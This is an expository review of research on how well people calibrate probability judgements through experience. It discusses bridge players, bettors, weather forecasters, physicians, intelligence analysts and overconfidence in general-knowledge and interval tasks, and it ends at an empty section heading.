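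The experts' perfect record on certainties rests on only about 11 judgements (2.5% of 448). Even if their certainties were wrong as often as the amateurs' were, 11 independent ones would all be right about 6% of the time. The clearer difference is that the experts hardly ever claimed to be certain, while the amateurs did so about 196 times and were wrong more than a fifth of the time.

Doubling provides evidence that doesn't depend on players' numerical estimates, since a player who doubles is betting that the contract will fail. Doubling four hearts may gain only 50 points if the declarer falls one trick short, but it loses 170 if the contract succeeds, so it is worthwhile only if the contract fails more than 77% of the time. The contracts that amateurs doubled failed 53% of the time, compared with 96% for the experts. The experts may have had easier decisions, though. Good players sometimes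 bid a contract they expect to lose, because the penalty is smaller than what their opponents would otherwise score, and the opponents can double such a contract with little risk.

### From a feeling to a number

Keren's explanation starts from related items, which are judgement problems similar enough that people can use the result of one to judge the next. A pair who bid four hearts on a weak hand and fail can use that result when they judge their next weak hand. In a general knowledge quiz, learning the capital of Brazil gives you almost no help in deciding how sure to be about the longest river in Europe.

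In Keren's account, a player first forms a sense of certainty and then translates it into a number. Experience with many related deals and prompt results can improve the sense of certainty, but learning to translate it accurately takes practice with numbers. People can therefore play for many years and still be poorly calibrated, as his amateurs were. Seeing plenty of results doesn't make them recall how likely each contract had seemed, or give them practice in putting a percentage on it.

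It is less clear where the experts got their practice with numbers. Krawczyk and Wilamowski point out that players rarely make explicit forecasts, and never say them aloud before play ends. Experts may discuss the chances afterwards, or pick up the percentages from books.

As with the novices who judged blood cells, we can't fully separate the two steps using the amateurs' numbers alone. But the doubles suggest that the amateurs' judgement was at fault as well as their numbers, because players can double without stating a percentage.

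### A larger test of amateurs

Krawczyk and Wilamowski repeated the study with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw, collecting 2,318 forecasts. These players were poorly calibrated too. About 40% of the contracts they gave almost no chance succeeded, while only about 75% of those they considered certain or nearly certain did. Judging by the published regressions, their forecasts were about 7 or 8 points too high on average, but the errors were much larger at the two ends of the scale, where forecasts were too low for the least likely contracts and too high for the most likely ones. Their forecasts had some resolution, since the contracts they favoured succeeded more often.

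Unlike Keren's amateurs, these players did not favour their own side, and defenders' forecasts were similar to declarers'. Krawczyk and Wilamowski suggest that players may have been guarding against disappointment, since a declarer who has predicted success feels worse about failing.

Players' errors were no smaller at the two tournaments that rewarded accuracy with money than at the others, where the prize did not depend on accuracy. At those two, three players picked at random could earn up to 200 złoty (about €46), depending on their Brier scores. The comparison is a weak test of whether people would do better if they tried harder, because each player had little chance of winning anything. Players also chose which deals to judge, and on average gave forecasts for only 12 out of 27.

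### Practice, talent or study?

Keren's comparison cannot show that practice made the experts well calibrated, because nobody assigned players at random to become experts. The amateurs played less often, but they probably also differed from the experts in talent and motivation. People who judge chances well are more likely to win, which may encourage them to keep playing until they become experts.

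The two groups were also predicting different events, even when they had the same cards. An amateur's contract may fail because of a blunder that an expert would not make. A well-calibrated amateur would allow for blunders, but blunders make the result harder to predict.

Another difficulty is that serious players often study tables of card odds. For example, if the opponents hold five cards in a suit between them, those cards split three and two about 68% of the time. A declarer who needs this split, and also needs a particular opponent to hold a certain card, can multiply 68% by a half to get about 34%. With practice, a player may see the answer at once, but that intuition developed from explicit instruction in probability.

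Such tables could not have been enough for Keren's experts, because they had not yet seen their partners' cards. They had to work out from the bids what everyone held and judge how well everyone would play. Experience seems the more likely source of that knowledge, although players can also learn about bidding from teachers. Bridge: A MindSport for All's *NPCs Coaches and Development Report* (2022) lists coaching and technical skills among players' advice for improving, and not studying enough among their regrets. Nobody appears to have measured how much studying odds contributes to calibration, so Keren's experts are not a clear example of untaught judgement.

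Prompt feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence, even among competitive players. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, had members of a local bridge club predict their results before each session over two months. They learned their results afterwards but kept predicting better ones than they got, and the weaker players overestimated the most. They knew how good they were compared with the others and remembered their past results without bias. Predicting your own score may involve more wishful thinking than judging a single contract, so this result doesn't contradict Keren's finding. But these players judged related items, got prompt results and practised stating numbers, and still didn't become calibrated.

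Chess players show a similar pattern. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament players with almost 19 years' experience on average. Chess ratings predict how well players will score against each other, and on average these players thought they deserved a rating 89 points higher than their own. A player rated 89 points above an opponent should score about 63 points in 100 games against them, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. The top-rated players were calibrated, while the low-rated ones overestimated themselves the most.

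Bad luck probably explains little of the gap between the low-rated players' ratings and the ratings they claimed. Some of them may have been unlucky, and so right to think themselves better than their ratings, but a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed.

### Racetrack bettors

Racetrack bettors have many of the advantages that Keren thought made experts well calibrated. Races are much alike, the results come within minutes, and mistakes cost money. In *Assessing Bettors' Ability to Process Dynamic Information*, Johnson, O'Brien and Sung contrast bettors with physicians, whose feedback is often delayed and inconsistent.

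Bettors rarely state probabilities, but researchers can infer them from the odds. In pari-mutuel betting, the track pools the money, takes a cut and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. If a horse attracts 20% of the money, bettors collectively treat it as having a 20% chance of winning. Griffith's 1949 study, *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, compared this "psychological probability" with how often horses won. According to Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets*, Griffith found that the two were closely related, but favourites won more often than their odds implied.

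Later research found the same bias around the world, and the opposite error for outsiders. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) report that people who back the favourite in every race lose about 5.5% of their money, while those who back horses at 100/1 or longer lose about 61%. At exactly 100/1, a 61% loss means that the horse wins about once in 259 races, but its backers would need it to win once in 101 to break even.

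This could mean that bettors enjoy long odds rather than misjudge them. Snowberg and Wolfers tested this by checking whether each explanation could also account for more complicated bets, such as naming the first two horses to finish. The evidence favoured misjudged probabilities. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) argues instead that racetracks mislead uninformed bettors by overstating outsiders' chances. If so, the bias comes partly from what racetracks tell bettors rather than from what bettors learn by watching races.

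Johnson and colleagues offer what looks like better evidence of learning from results. They analysed 1,671 races run between 1995 and 2000 at Wolverhampton, an English racetrack. Horses starting towards the outside had an advantage, which changed from year to year as staff altered how they raked and watered the sand, often without announcing it. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the odds reflected 98% of the information that starting position gave about the winner, and that bettors had apparently learned it from past results.

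The 98% figure is probably misleading. It relies on an estimate that starting position explains 12.8% of the variation in which horses win. The baseline for that estimate matches giving every horse a 1 in 13 chance, but the average race had fewer than ten runners. Much of the 12.8% therefore seems to come from knowing how many horses ran. In the simplest model for 2000, starting further out gave practically no advantage, yet by the same calculation starting position explained 12.75% of the variation.

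A more direct test is to compare horses with the same odds, among which the advantage should disappear if bettors have allowed for it. Across all six years, the simplest model implies that a horse was about 3.7% more likely to win than one starting a place further in, and still about 3.4% more likely among horses with the same odds. In 1995, when the advantage was largest, adjusting for the odds did not reduce it. In the later years the advantage was too small to distinguish reliably from chance, so bettors may have had little to learn.

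Even if the odds were accurate, they would reflect the crowd's combined knowledge, and individual bettors could still be poorly calibrated. The Wolverhampton odds also reflected the views of bookmakers, owners and trainers. Today's odds are an even poorer measure of human intuition, because computers place many of the bets. Thoroughbred Daily News' *State of the Industry* attributes about 20% to 30% of the $11.8 billion bet on American racing in 2025 to computer-assisted betting. According to the Illinois Racing Board, last-moment bets by computer-assisted bettors and ordinary customers can change the odds dramatically.

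Football bettors who stated their own probabilities were poorly calibrated. Chegere, Falco and colleagues (2022), in *It's a Sure Win!*, studied 729 regular bettors in Dar es Salaam, of whom 60% bet every day and 45% had at most a primary education. Some bet on an English football match, and others on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with the same odds. Those who chose an urn bet put their chance of winning at 78% on average. Those who chose a football bet put theirs about 16 percentage points higher, but were no more likely to win. The published version, *The Magic of the Game* (2025), reports the same pattern.

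Showing people the probabilities implied by the football odds made no clear difference. The bettors may also have misjudged their own record. On average they reported winning money over the previous two weeks, which Chegere and colleagues take as a hint that they remembered wins better than losses. But better memory might not have made them well calibrated, since the bridge players in Simons's study remembered their results accurately and were still overconfident.

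## Weather forecasters, physicians and intelligence analysts

Bridge players and bettors learn their results quickly but seldom state a probability. American weather forecasters regularly state one, because the National Weather Service has included a chance of rain in its public forecasts nationwide since 1965. They find out within a day or two whether it rained. Physicians may judge just as many cases, but they seldom state a probability for a diagnosis and don't always learn whether it was right. Intelligence analysts forecast events that may take months to unfold, and they are seldom shown how their past forecasts turned out.

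### The chance of rain

An official 30% forecast of precipitation means a 30% chance of at least a hundredth of an inch of rain or snow at any one point in the area. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied these forecasts for years. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), they concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities, which meteorologists call "reliable", for both precipitation and temperature.

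Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked about 1.4 million National Weather Service forecasts against the rain recorded at 734 weather stations between 2008 and 2010. From October to March, the service's next-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.090, whereas forecasting the base rate every time would have scored 0.170.

Most of the individual percentages failed the researchers' calibration test, but there were so many forecasts that the test could detect very small errors. Forecasters who said 40% on 10,000 occasions, for example, would have failed if it had rained on 42% of them. Bickel and colleagues suggest that adding five points to next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would improve their calibration. An error of five points gives a calibration error of 0.0025, compared with about 0.065 for the novices who judged blood cells.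 Some of the error arose because the service's website showed no figure when the chance was 0%, and usually none when it was 10%, and the researchers counted every blank as 0%.

Besides experience of outcomes, forecasters had years of practice at putting numbers on their forecasts, and at least some also received feedback on their performance. By 1967 the service's Central Region was producing a printout of checks on past forecasts, and a technical memorandum that year discussed using it to improve rain probabilities.

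Weather forecasters may have had little instruction in probability. Murphy and Winkler surveyed 689 of them in 1972 and, in *Probability Forecasts* (1974), recommended training them in probability and statistics, preferably with a self-study manual. The forecasters' published percentages may not always have matched their real opinions, because about half were influenced by how they thought the public understood the numbers. Some moved their forecasts closer to a plain yes or no, and others moved them towards the base rate.

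Forecasters also had help from computers. To measure how much this helped, Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, asked 15 forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle for the chance of rain before and after they saw a computer's estimate. On average the forecasters moved about a fifth of the way towards the computer's figure, and their scores hardly changed. For example, a forecaster who had said 30% and then saw 50% would typically move to 34%.

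This suggests that the forecasters were not just copying the computer's probabilities. But they had looked at all their other information before making the first forecast, and they knew that the computer took too little account of local mountains. The experiment is also not strong evidence of good calibration. Murphy and Winkler thought the match between forecasts and frequencies looked quite poor at these two offices, although many of the frequencies came from only a few forecasts.

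### Ranges for tomorrow's temperature

Forecasters had less practice at putting probabilities on temperatures, which public forecasts gave as single figures. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) tested four Denver forecasters, who averaged 26 years of forecasting but only about six years of giving probabilities. Two of them chose ranges that they thought had a 50% and a 75% chance of containing the day's high or the night's low. The other two used ranges with fixed widths of 5°F and 9°F, and gave the probability that each would contain the temperature.

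| Task | Probability | Temperatures inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a range for a fixed probability | 50% | 45% |
| Choose a range for a fixed probability | 75% | 73% |
| State a probability for a 5°F range | 60% on average | 46% |
| State a probability for a 9°F range | 80% on average | 66% |

The forecasters who chose their own ranges were well calibrated, and their ranges were informative. Their 50% ranges averaged about 6°F wide, while ranges based on past temperatures for the time of year would have been about 15°F wide. The forecasters may have learned how wide to make their ranges from their daily work. A forecaster who predicts a temperature each day and then sees the real one learns how far off the predictions usually are, without ever stating a probability.

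Although these averages are good, the forecasters underestimated how much harder it is to forecast 24 hours ahead than 12. Their 50% ranges contained the temperature 52% of the time for forecasts 12 hours ahead, but only 39% of the time for forecasts 24 hours ahead. They had made the ranges only slightly wider for the longer period.

The other two forecasters were overconfident, by about 14 percentage points for both widths. Choosing a range may be easier than putting a probability on one, but different people did the two tasks, so the difference could equally be due to the people. Even the overconfident forecasters did better than participants in many experiments on other subjects. Murphy and Winkler attribute this to the forecasters' knowledge of meteorology, though practice with rain percentages could also have helped. All four forecasters also met with the researchers and received lengthy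 written instructions on how to express their uncertainty, so they had some training in this skill.

### Numbers shaped by company policy

The Weather Channel, a private American broadcaster, shows how a forecasting organisation can spoil its forecasters' calibration. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked the channel's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months. Its same-day forecasts were well calibrated when they gave a 40% to 90% chance of rain. But rain followed only 5.5% of the nearly 5,000 same-day forecasts that gave a 20% chance.

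The software seems to have been the cause. Forecasters could change the percentage only indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest change to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry weather, so the program apparently treated all the low percentages much the same.

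The company also avoided saying 50%, because it believed that viewers would take this as an admission that it didn't know. Rain fell only about a fifth of the time, so a 50% chance would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. When forecasting eight days ahead, the company gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. These long-range forecasts came almost entirely from computers, and were so poor that giving the base rate every time would have scored better. In the later, larger study, Bickel and colleagues found that when the company gave a 70% chance for the next day, it rained 84% of the time.

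In Keren's terms, the forecasters may have had a sound sense of certainty that the software and company policy then translated badly into numbers. Bickel and Kim believe that the forecasters added considerable skill to the computers' output, at least for forecasts up to six days ahead.

### Physicians and pneumonia

Physicians have done much worse than weather forecasters. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) had physicians examine 1,531 patients who came in with a cough and estimate each one's chance of having pneumonia. Chest X-rays then showed who had it. Patients given higher probabilities were more likely to have pneumonia, so the estimates had some resolution. But even among patients given the highest estimates, which averaged about 88%, fewer than 20% had pneumonia.

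*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) also found that clinicians overestimate the chance of disease. The researchers surveyed 553 American clinicians, most of them physicians, who read about four imaginary patients and estimated the chance of disease before and after a test. The researchers then compared the median estimates with ranges based on published evidence.

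| Disease | Before the test: clinicians | Before the test: evidence | After a positive test: clinicians | After a positive test: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Much of the error was in the clinicians' estimates before the test. According to the evidence, a positive X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6. Someone who starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, should therefore end up at about 10 to 1, or 91%, close to the clinicians' 95%. Their 50% for breast cancer is also fairly consistent with their mistaken starting estimate of 5%. For the heart patient, however, they also gave the test result far too much weight. It should have raised their estimate from 10% to only about 20%,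 not 70%.

The errors before the test are more surprising, because it seems that physicians could learn from experience how common a disease is among patients with particular symptoms. But the clinicians were reading about patients instead of examining them, and written problems can make people's judgement look worse than it is. The pneumonia study is better evidence on this point because its patients were real.

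### Are these tests fair to physicians?

Physicians seldom have to state a probability. They decide whether to order an X-ray or prescribe an antibiotic, so a physician who says "88%" may mean only "I would treat this patient." Lack of practice in stating probabilities could therefore explain some of the miscalibration. But weather forecasters attached levels of confidence to their forecasts with good results in an experiment at Salt Lake City in the winter of 1949–50, long before the national programme. A physician who correctly judged a probability to be 20% would also have to use the scale very oddly to report it as 88%.

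Physicians also have good reason to worry more about missing a disease than about raising a false alarm. Suppose that failing to treat pneumonia does nine times as much harm as treating someone who doesn't have it. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 10%. A physician who puts the chance at 15% should treat the patient, but the difference in harm is no reason to raise the estimate to 88%.

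A habit of caution could lead physicians to overestimate the chance of a bad outcome, but it can't explain all of their errors, because they can also be too hopeful. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and Determinants of Error in Doctors' Prognoses in Terminally Ill Patients*, asked 343 doctors how long 468 hospice patients would live. Overall, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of about five.

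Physicians' calibration may depend more on which patients they see and what they find out about them afterwards. Physicians who trained on hospital wards, where pneumonia is common, may overestimate how likely it is in a walk-in clinic. Treatment also hides mistakes. If a physician prescribes antibiotics to 100 patients she thinks have pneumonia, and only 20 of them do, most of the other 80 will get better anyway. She sees nearly 100 recoveries and may count them all as correct diagnoses. A weather forecaster can't make this mistake, because a forecast of rain doesn't change the weather.

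If this is right, physicians may be poorly calibrated because their experience contains much less information about probabilities than its length suggests. Their poor calibration therefore doesn't show that people can't learn probabilities from experience. We can't tell from these studies how well calibrated the same physicians would be if they learned every patient's true diagnosis.

### Intelligence analysts

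Intelligence analysts tell governments how likely events are, such as an election being postponed or a ceasefire breaking down. Mandel and Barnes examined forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014) and *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018). Kelly and Mandel report in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* that the analysts were underconfident across more than 2,000 forecasts. Events they called likely happened more often than they had said, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

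The 2014 study covered 1,514 of the forecasts and found good resolution and good calibration. The main fault was underconfidence, whereas random error in choosing numbers would usually have produced overconfidence.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability causes the analysts' underconfidence. Analysts answer to people who will remember a confident forecast that went wrong, so it is safer for them to sound a little less sure than they feel. Consistent with this, the analysts were more underconfident about matters more important to policymakers. They were also more underconfident about harder forecasts, whereas people answering quiz questions tend to be most overconfident on the hard ones. But nobody assigned topics to analysts at random, and the important topics may have differed in other ways.

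A test with nothing at stake gives the accountability explanation mixed support. Before a training course, Kelly and Mandel asked 70 Canadian analysts about the populations of cities. They expected the analysts to be overconfident because nobody would hold them to account for their answers. The analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges but underconfident when they judged whether statements were true or false. Either years of caution had become a habit or accountability is not the only cause of underconfidence. Analysts aren't always underconfident at work either. A 1975 study found that American analysts were slightly but consistently overconfident when forecasting military events.

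The Canadian analysts' success is puzzling because Kelly and Mandel say that analysts get little or no timely performance feedback. However, analysts follow the news in their own regions, so they eventually see many of the outcomes. Their questions may also have been easier than they seem, as many political forecasts simply predict that things will stay as they are. Colleagues and managers usually review a report before it goes out, so its probabilities may not be one person's judgement. Analysts as a group also had some training, since 73% of those who answered the questions about cities had some background in statistics or probability.

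### Does calibration carry over to other questions?

Keren gave meteorologists general knowledge questions to test whether they had learned a general skill of matching numbers to their feelings. Such a skill should make them well calibrated on other subjects too, but they did no better than students. Keren never published the study, so it deserves less weight than his work on bridge. But the result fits his idea that people learn calibration from related items.

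Calibration may not carry over even to a slightly different question about rain. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, had 14 forecasters in St. Louis give the chance of rain at each of five rain gauges, and the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges across the area. The single-gauge forecasts were reliable, but the area forecasts were much too low, although the forecasters knew the local weather equally well in both cases and had a written definition of each probability.

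Rain somewhere in an area is at least as likely as rain at any one point in it, and often more likely. If two places each have an independent 30% chance of rain, the chance that at least one gets rain is 51%. Yet in 89% of cases the forecasters gave the whole area the same chance as the gauge with the highest chance. In 8% they gave the area a lower chance, which is incoherent, and in only 3% they gave it a higher one.

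Some of the St. Louis forecasters may have confused two meanings of "chance of rain" and so misunderstood the question instead of misjudging the weather. In the 1972 survey, only 40% of forecasters preferred the official definition, and 36% thought the phrase should mean the chance of rain somewhere in the area. But the St. Louis forecasters' everyday work had given them feedback on only one of these probabilities, because the service checked its forecasts against a single official rain gauge.

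## General knowledge questions and intervals that are too narrow

The meteorologists whom Keren tested on general knowledge did no better than students, who usually do badly. Psychologists test general knowledge in two main ways. In one, a person chooses between two answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants, and says how confident they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. In the other, the person gives a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing a quantity, such as the population of Burma.

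People tend to be overconfident in both tests, but far more so with ranges. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed results from the two-answer test. In 95 groups whose questions were not clearly chosen at random, average confidence was 73%, but only 64% of the answers were right. For ranges, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that 20% to 50% of true values fell outside limits that should have missed only 2%. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, asked three groups to give 90% ranges for the area of an irregular shape. The ranges contained the right answer 20%, 39% and 29% of the time.

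Few of these people can have had much practice at stating probabilities. Even so, results from the two-answer test are weaker evidence against untrained judgement than they seem, because they depend heavily on the questions. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Because of this pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect, a researcher can make the same people look overconfident or underconfident by choosing different questions.

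### Questions that mislead

Sensible clues lead people to the wrong answer on some questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which anyone who associates potatoes with Ireland is likely to get wrong. They warned that nobody can be perfectly calibrated on a set of such questions.

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed a theory of how confident people feel in their answers to general knowledge questions. According to the theory, a person who is asked which of two German cities is larger first tries to remember the populations. If that fails, the person looks for a clue that separates the two cities, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top division. In West Germany at the time, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone who has learned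 this frequency from experience will choose the city with the team and feel about 91% sure. A person who finds no clue will guess and say 50%.

Suppose a quizmaster has 100 pairs of cities to which the football clue applies. The clue gives the right answer for 91 and the wrong answer for 9. The quizmaster wants an interesting quiz, so he uses all 9 misleading pairs and only 11 of the others. A person who relies on the clue will get 11 out of 20 right, or 55%, while feeling 91% sure. That person would be perfectly calibrated on all 100 pairs but would look badly overconfident on the quiz.

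To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 questions from an existing general knowledge quiz and 300 questions about city populations. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked about every pair. Juslin and colleagues later compared their 95 groups with 35 others whose questions were drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world.

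| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstanz students, general knowledge quiz | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Konstanz students, random pairs of cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| 95 groups, other questions | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| 35 groups, random questions | 73% | 72% | 1 |

In the review, average confidence was the same for both kinds of question, as the theory predicts, and only accuracy differed. The students in Konstanz got no feedback during the test, and warning them about overconfidence did not change their answers. They may have learned about German cities at school, but that would not have trained them in probability. These results are some of the best evidence that people can state reasonable probabilities without training, at least on average.

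Much like the listeners in Clarke's experiment, the students had roughly the right overall level of confidence but were not well calibrated at every level. When they said they were certain about a pair of cities, they were right 91% of the time, and at the lower end of the scale they were underconfident.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. Their stated confidence on the quiz implied about 33 correct answers, but they estimated about 25, and the true figure was about 26. Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people make such estimates by thinking of earlier tests, which usually contained tricky questions. This fits the students' estimates for the city questions, which were only about 27 per set when they had got about 36 right. But both estimates are close to half of 50, so a habit of saying "about half" would explain them equally well.

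### How much of the hard–easy effect is real?

Random questions also tend to be easier, so the hard–easy effect alone might explain why overconfidence disappears. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who made this objection in 1992, asked people which of two American states had a higher voting rate or level of education. People were right only about half the time and were overconfident. Gigerenzer and colleagues had found that overconfidence returned when they looked only at city questions as difficult as those in the quiz. They concluded that overconfidence depended on how the questions were selected rather than on their subject. But they had picked out questions that many students got wrong, so the overconfidence could have arisen because the questions were misleading or because they were hard.

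Juslin and colleagues tried to separate the effects of question selection and difficulty by comparing sets of equal difficulty. Where people got about 65% right, overconfidence averaged 10 points for the ordinary sets and 5 points for the randomly drawn ones. Selection therefore seems to matter apart from difficulty, although random selection removed only half of the overconfidence on these hard questions.

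They also argue that much of the hard–easy effect comes from the way researchers measure it. A person who gets half the answers right cannot be underconfident on a scale that starts at 50%, and one who gets everything right cannot be overconfident. Random error in choosing numbers near the ends of the scale can go only one way, so it looks like overconfidence on hard sets of questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

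Luck on the test has a similar effect. Suppose four people each know enough to get 75% of questions right in the long run, and all state 75% confidence. On a particular test, two of them score 80% and the other two 70%. The low scorers look 5 points overconfident and the high scorers 5 points underconfident, although all four are perfectly calibrated. To correct for this, Juslin and colleagues used half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

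With both corrections, the expected overconfidence on a random set of questions where people get half the answers right was 3 points, compared with about 12 points without them across all 35 groups. The corrected figure comes from 17 data sets from the researchers' own laboratory, and its margin of error allows for anything from no hard–easy effect to one about three-quarters of its original size. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the corrections could add up.

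I would be a mistake to explain away all overconfidence on hard questions like this.

A person with no useful clue about voting rates can always say 50%, but many people in Griffin and Tversky's study evidently gave a higher figure. Experience may teach people fairly well how far to trust a familiar clue, but not how to recognise when they have no good one.

### A few remembered cases

People give ranges that are too narrow even when questions are drawn at random. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) picked countries at random from a list of 188, and people's ranges for the populations were still much too narrow. They explain this with the naive sampling model, which Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) developed fully in *The naïve intuitive statistician*.

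In this model, a person who doesn't know the population of Burma starts with a related fact, such as that Burma is in Asia. The person then recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries and treats them as if they represented all of Asia. If asked for a range certain to contain the answer, the person gives the lowest and highest of the remembered figures. If asked for a 50% range, the person gives limits that enclose the middle half. The person describes the remembered cases accurately, and the only mistake is to overlook how few they are.

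This mistake is enough to make ranges far too narrow. Suppose that the person remembers *n* values, and that these and the unknown value are all random draws from the same group. Each of the *n* + 1 values is equally likely to be the highest, so the unknown one is above all the remembered ones with probability 1/(*n* + 1). It is below them all with the same probability. The chance that it lies between the lowest and the highest is therefore

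1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

| Cases remembered | Average share of the group that their range covers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 19 | 90% |

Someone who remembers the populations of five countries and feels certain that Burma's lies between the smallest and the largest will be right about 67% of the time. A 90% range based on the same five countries would leave out a little at each end, and would be right about 60% of the time if populations were evenly spread. Even the full range would need 19 remembered countries to cover 90% of the group.

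The values in a small sample usually lie closer together than those of the whole group, and their centre usually differs from the group's centre. Hansson and colleagues give the example of a range meant to cover 50% of the group, based on four values from a bell curve. The range would cover only 39% if it were centred correctly, and it covers 34% because it is usually off-centre.

The model is simpler than real memory. People probably remember large or famous countries more easily than small ones, so their samples are not random. That could make their ranges worse than the formula implies.

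### Making a range and judging one

People should do much better with the same few memories when they judge a range that someone else has given. If 60% of Asian countries have populations within that range, on average three of five remembered countries will fall inside it. A person may happen to recall two or four countries inside the range and say 40% or 80%, but these errors cancel out over many questions. The model therefore predicts that people will be overconfident when they make ranges but nearly calibrated when they judge them.

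Hansson and colleagues asked 20 students to give ranges for the populations of 120 countries, with a 50%, 75% and 100% probability of containing the true figure. Each of another 20 students received one person's ranges and stated the probability that each contained the true figure. The second group was much less overconfident than the first. When the second group then made their own ranges for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the first group. Their knowledge of the countries had not changed, so the difference must have come from the task.

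The judges were still overconfident by about 10 percentage points, although the model predicts almost no overconfidence. Hansson and colleagues suggest that this was because the two groups tended to remember the same countries. If the person who made a range and the person judging it both think of China, India and Japan, the range will contain all the cases the judge can think of, so it will seem more likely to contain the right answer than it is.

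Among the Denver weather forecasters, by contrast, those who chose their own temperature ranges were better calibrated than those who did not. They got daily feedback, so they may not have needed to work out a range from a few remembered temperatures.

### More facts, same hit rate

If people could use everything they had learned, more experience would make their ranges better. *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2004) tested this with the incomes of 136 invented companies. Participants went through the companies either twice or four times, guessing each income and receiving feedback. They then gave a best guess and three ranges for each company.

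The people with more training made more accurate best guesses, but their ranges were no better calibrated. Simulated people who relied on five remembered companies matched both groups most closely. Hansson and colleagues suggest that calibration is limited by how many cases a person can hold in mind at once, not by how many are in long-term memory.

This is weak evidence on its own, because each group had only 13 people and even the less trained group had made 272 guesses. The groups' ranges also differed in width, which the model did not predict. But experts show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Prims and Moore cite research in which experts were more accurate than novices but also more certain, so the two were often about equally overconfident.

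Lindskog, Winman and Juslin, in *Naïve Point Estimation*, found more support for the memory limit in four experiments on single guesses. If most companies in a market had either very low or very high revenues, anyone who could draw on many cases would see the two clusters. But the average of about four cases would often fall between the clusters, and such a small sample would give the impression that most values lie near the middle. Participants sometimes guessed values that they correctly identified, when asked, as the least likely.

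This agrees with Lewandowsky and colleagues' suggestion that people may store many cases but recall only a few for each question. It would explain how experience can produce good average guesses but poor ranges in the same person. Juslin's *Man as a naïve intuitive statistician*, a report on the wider research project, adds that the model correctly predicted a link between overconfidence and working memory capacity.

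### Does a lifetime of experience help?

Prims and Moore looked for effects of age in five studies with about 1,900 participants, aged 18 to 94. Participants guessed the weights of people in ten photographs, then said how likely another participant was to have got each possible score. Older people were no better at guessing weights, but they were slightly more certain about other people's scores. The correlation between age and certainty was about 0.11 across the first four studies, so age accounted for only about 1% of the variation in certainty.

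Prims and Moore conclude that a lifetime of experience may make people more confident instead of better calibrated. This measure doesn't support that conclusion very well, because participants of all ages were on average too uncertain about other people's scores. Being a little more certain would usually have brought them closer to the truth.

The participants' confidence in their estimates of their own scores is better evidence. In the fourth study, people were on average 34% sure that they had estimated their score exactly, but only 12% had. In the fifth, they were on average 40% sure, and 22% were right. Older people were more confident in both studies, with correlations of about 0.25, but were no better at guessing the weights, so they were probably more overconfident too.

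Age made no difference to how often people's ranges for the area of a shape contained the right answer. This is hard to reconcile with the memory account, because an earlier study by Hansson and others found that older people's ranges were more overconfident, as one would expect if they could hold fewer cases in mind. People looking at a shape may not need to recall other cases, but then the memory account can't explain why their ranges were so narrow.

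None of these studies followed the same people as they aged, and age is a poor measure of relevant experience, since few people regularly estimate areas and then check their answers. Prims and Moore point out that everyday feedback is often late, incomplete or flattering. Police officers, for example, grow more confident with experience that they can detect lies, but they may wait years for a trial verdict, and the verdict may not show who lied.

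### Is a narrow range a mistake?

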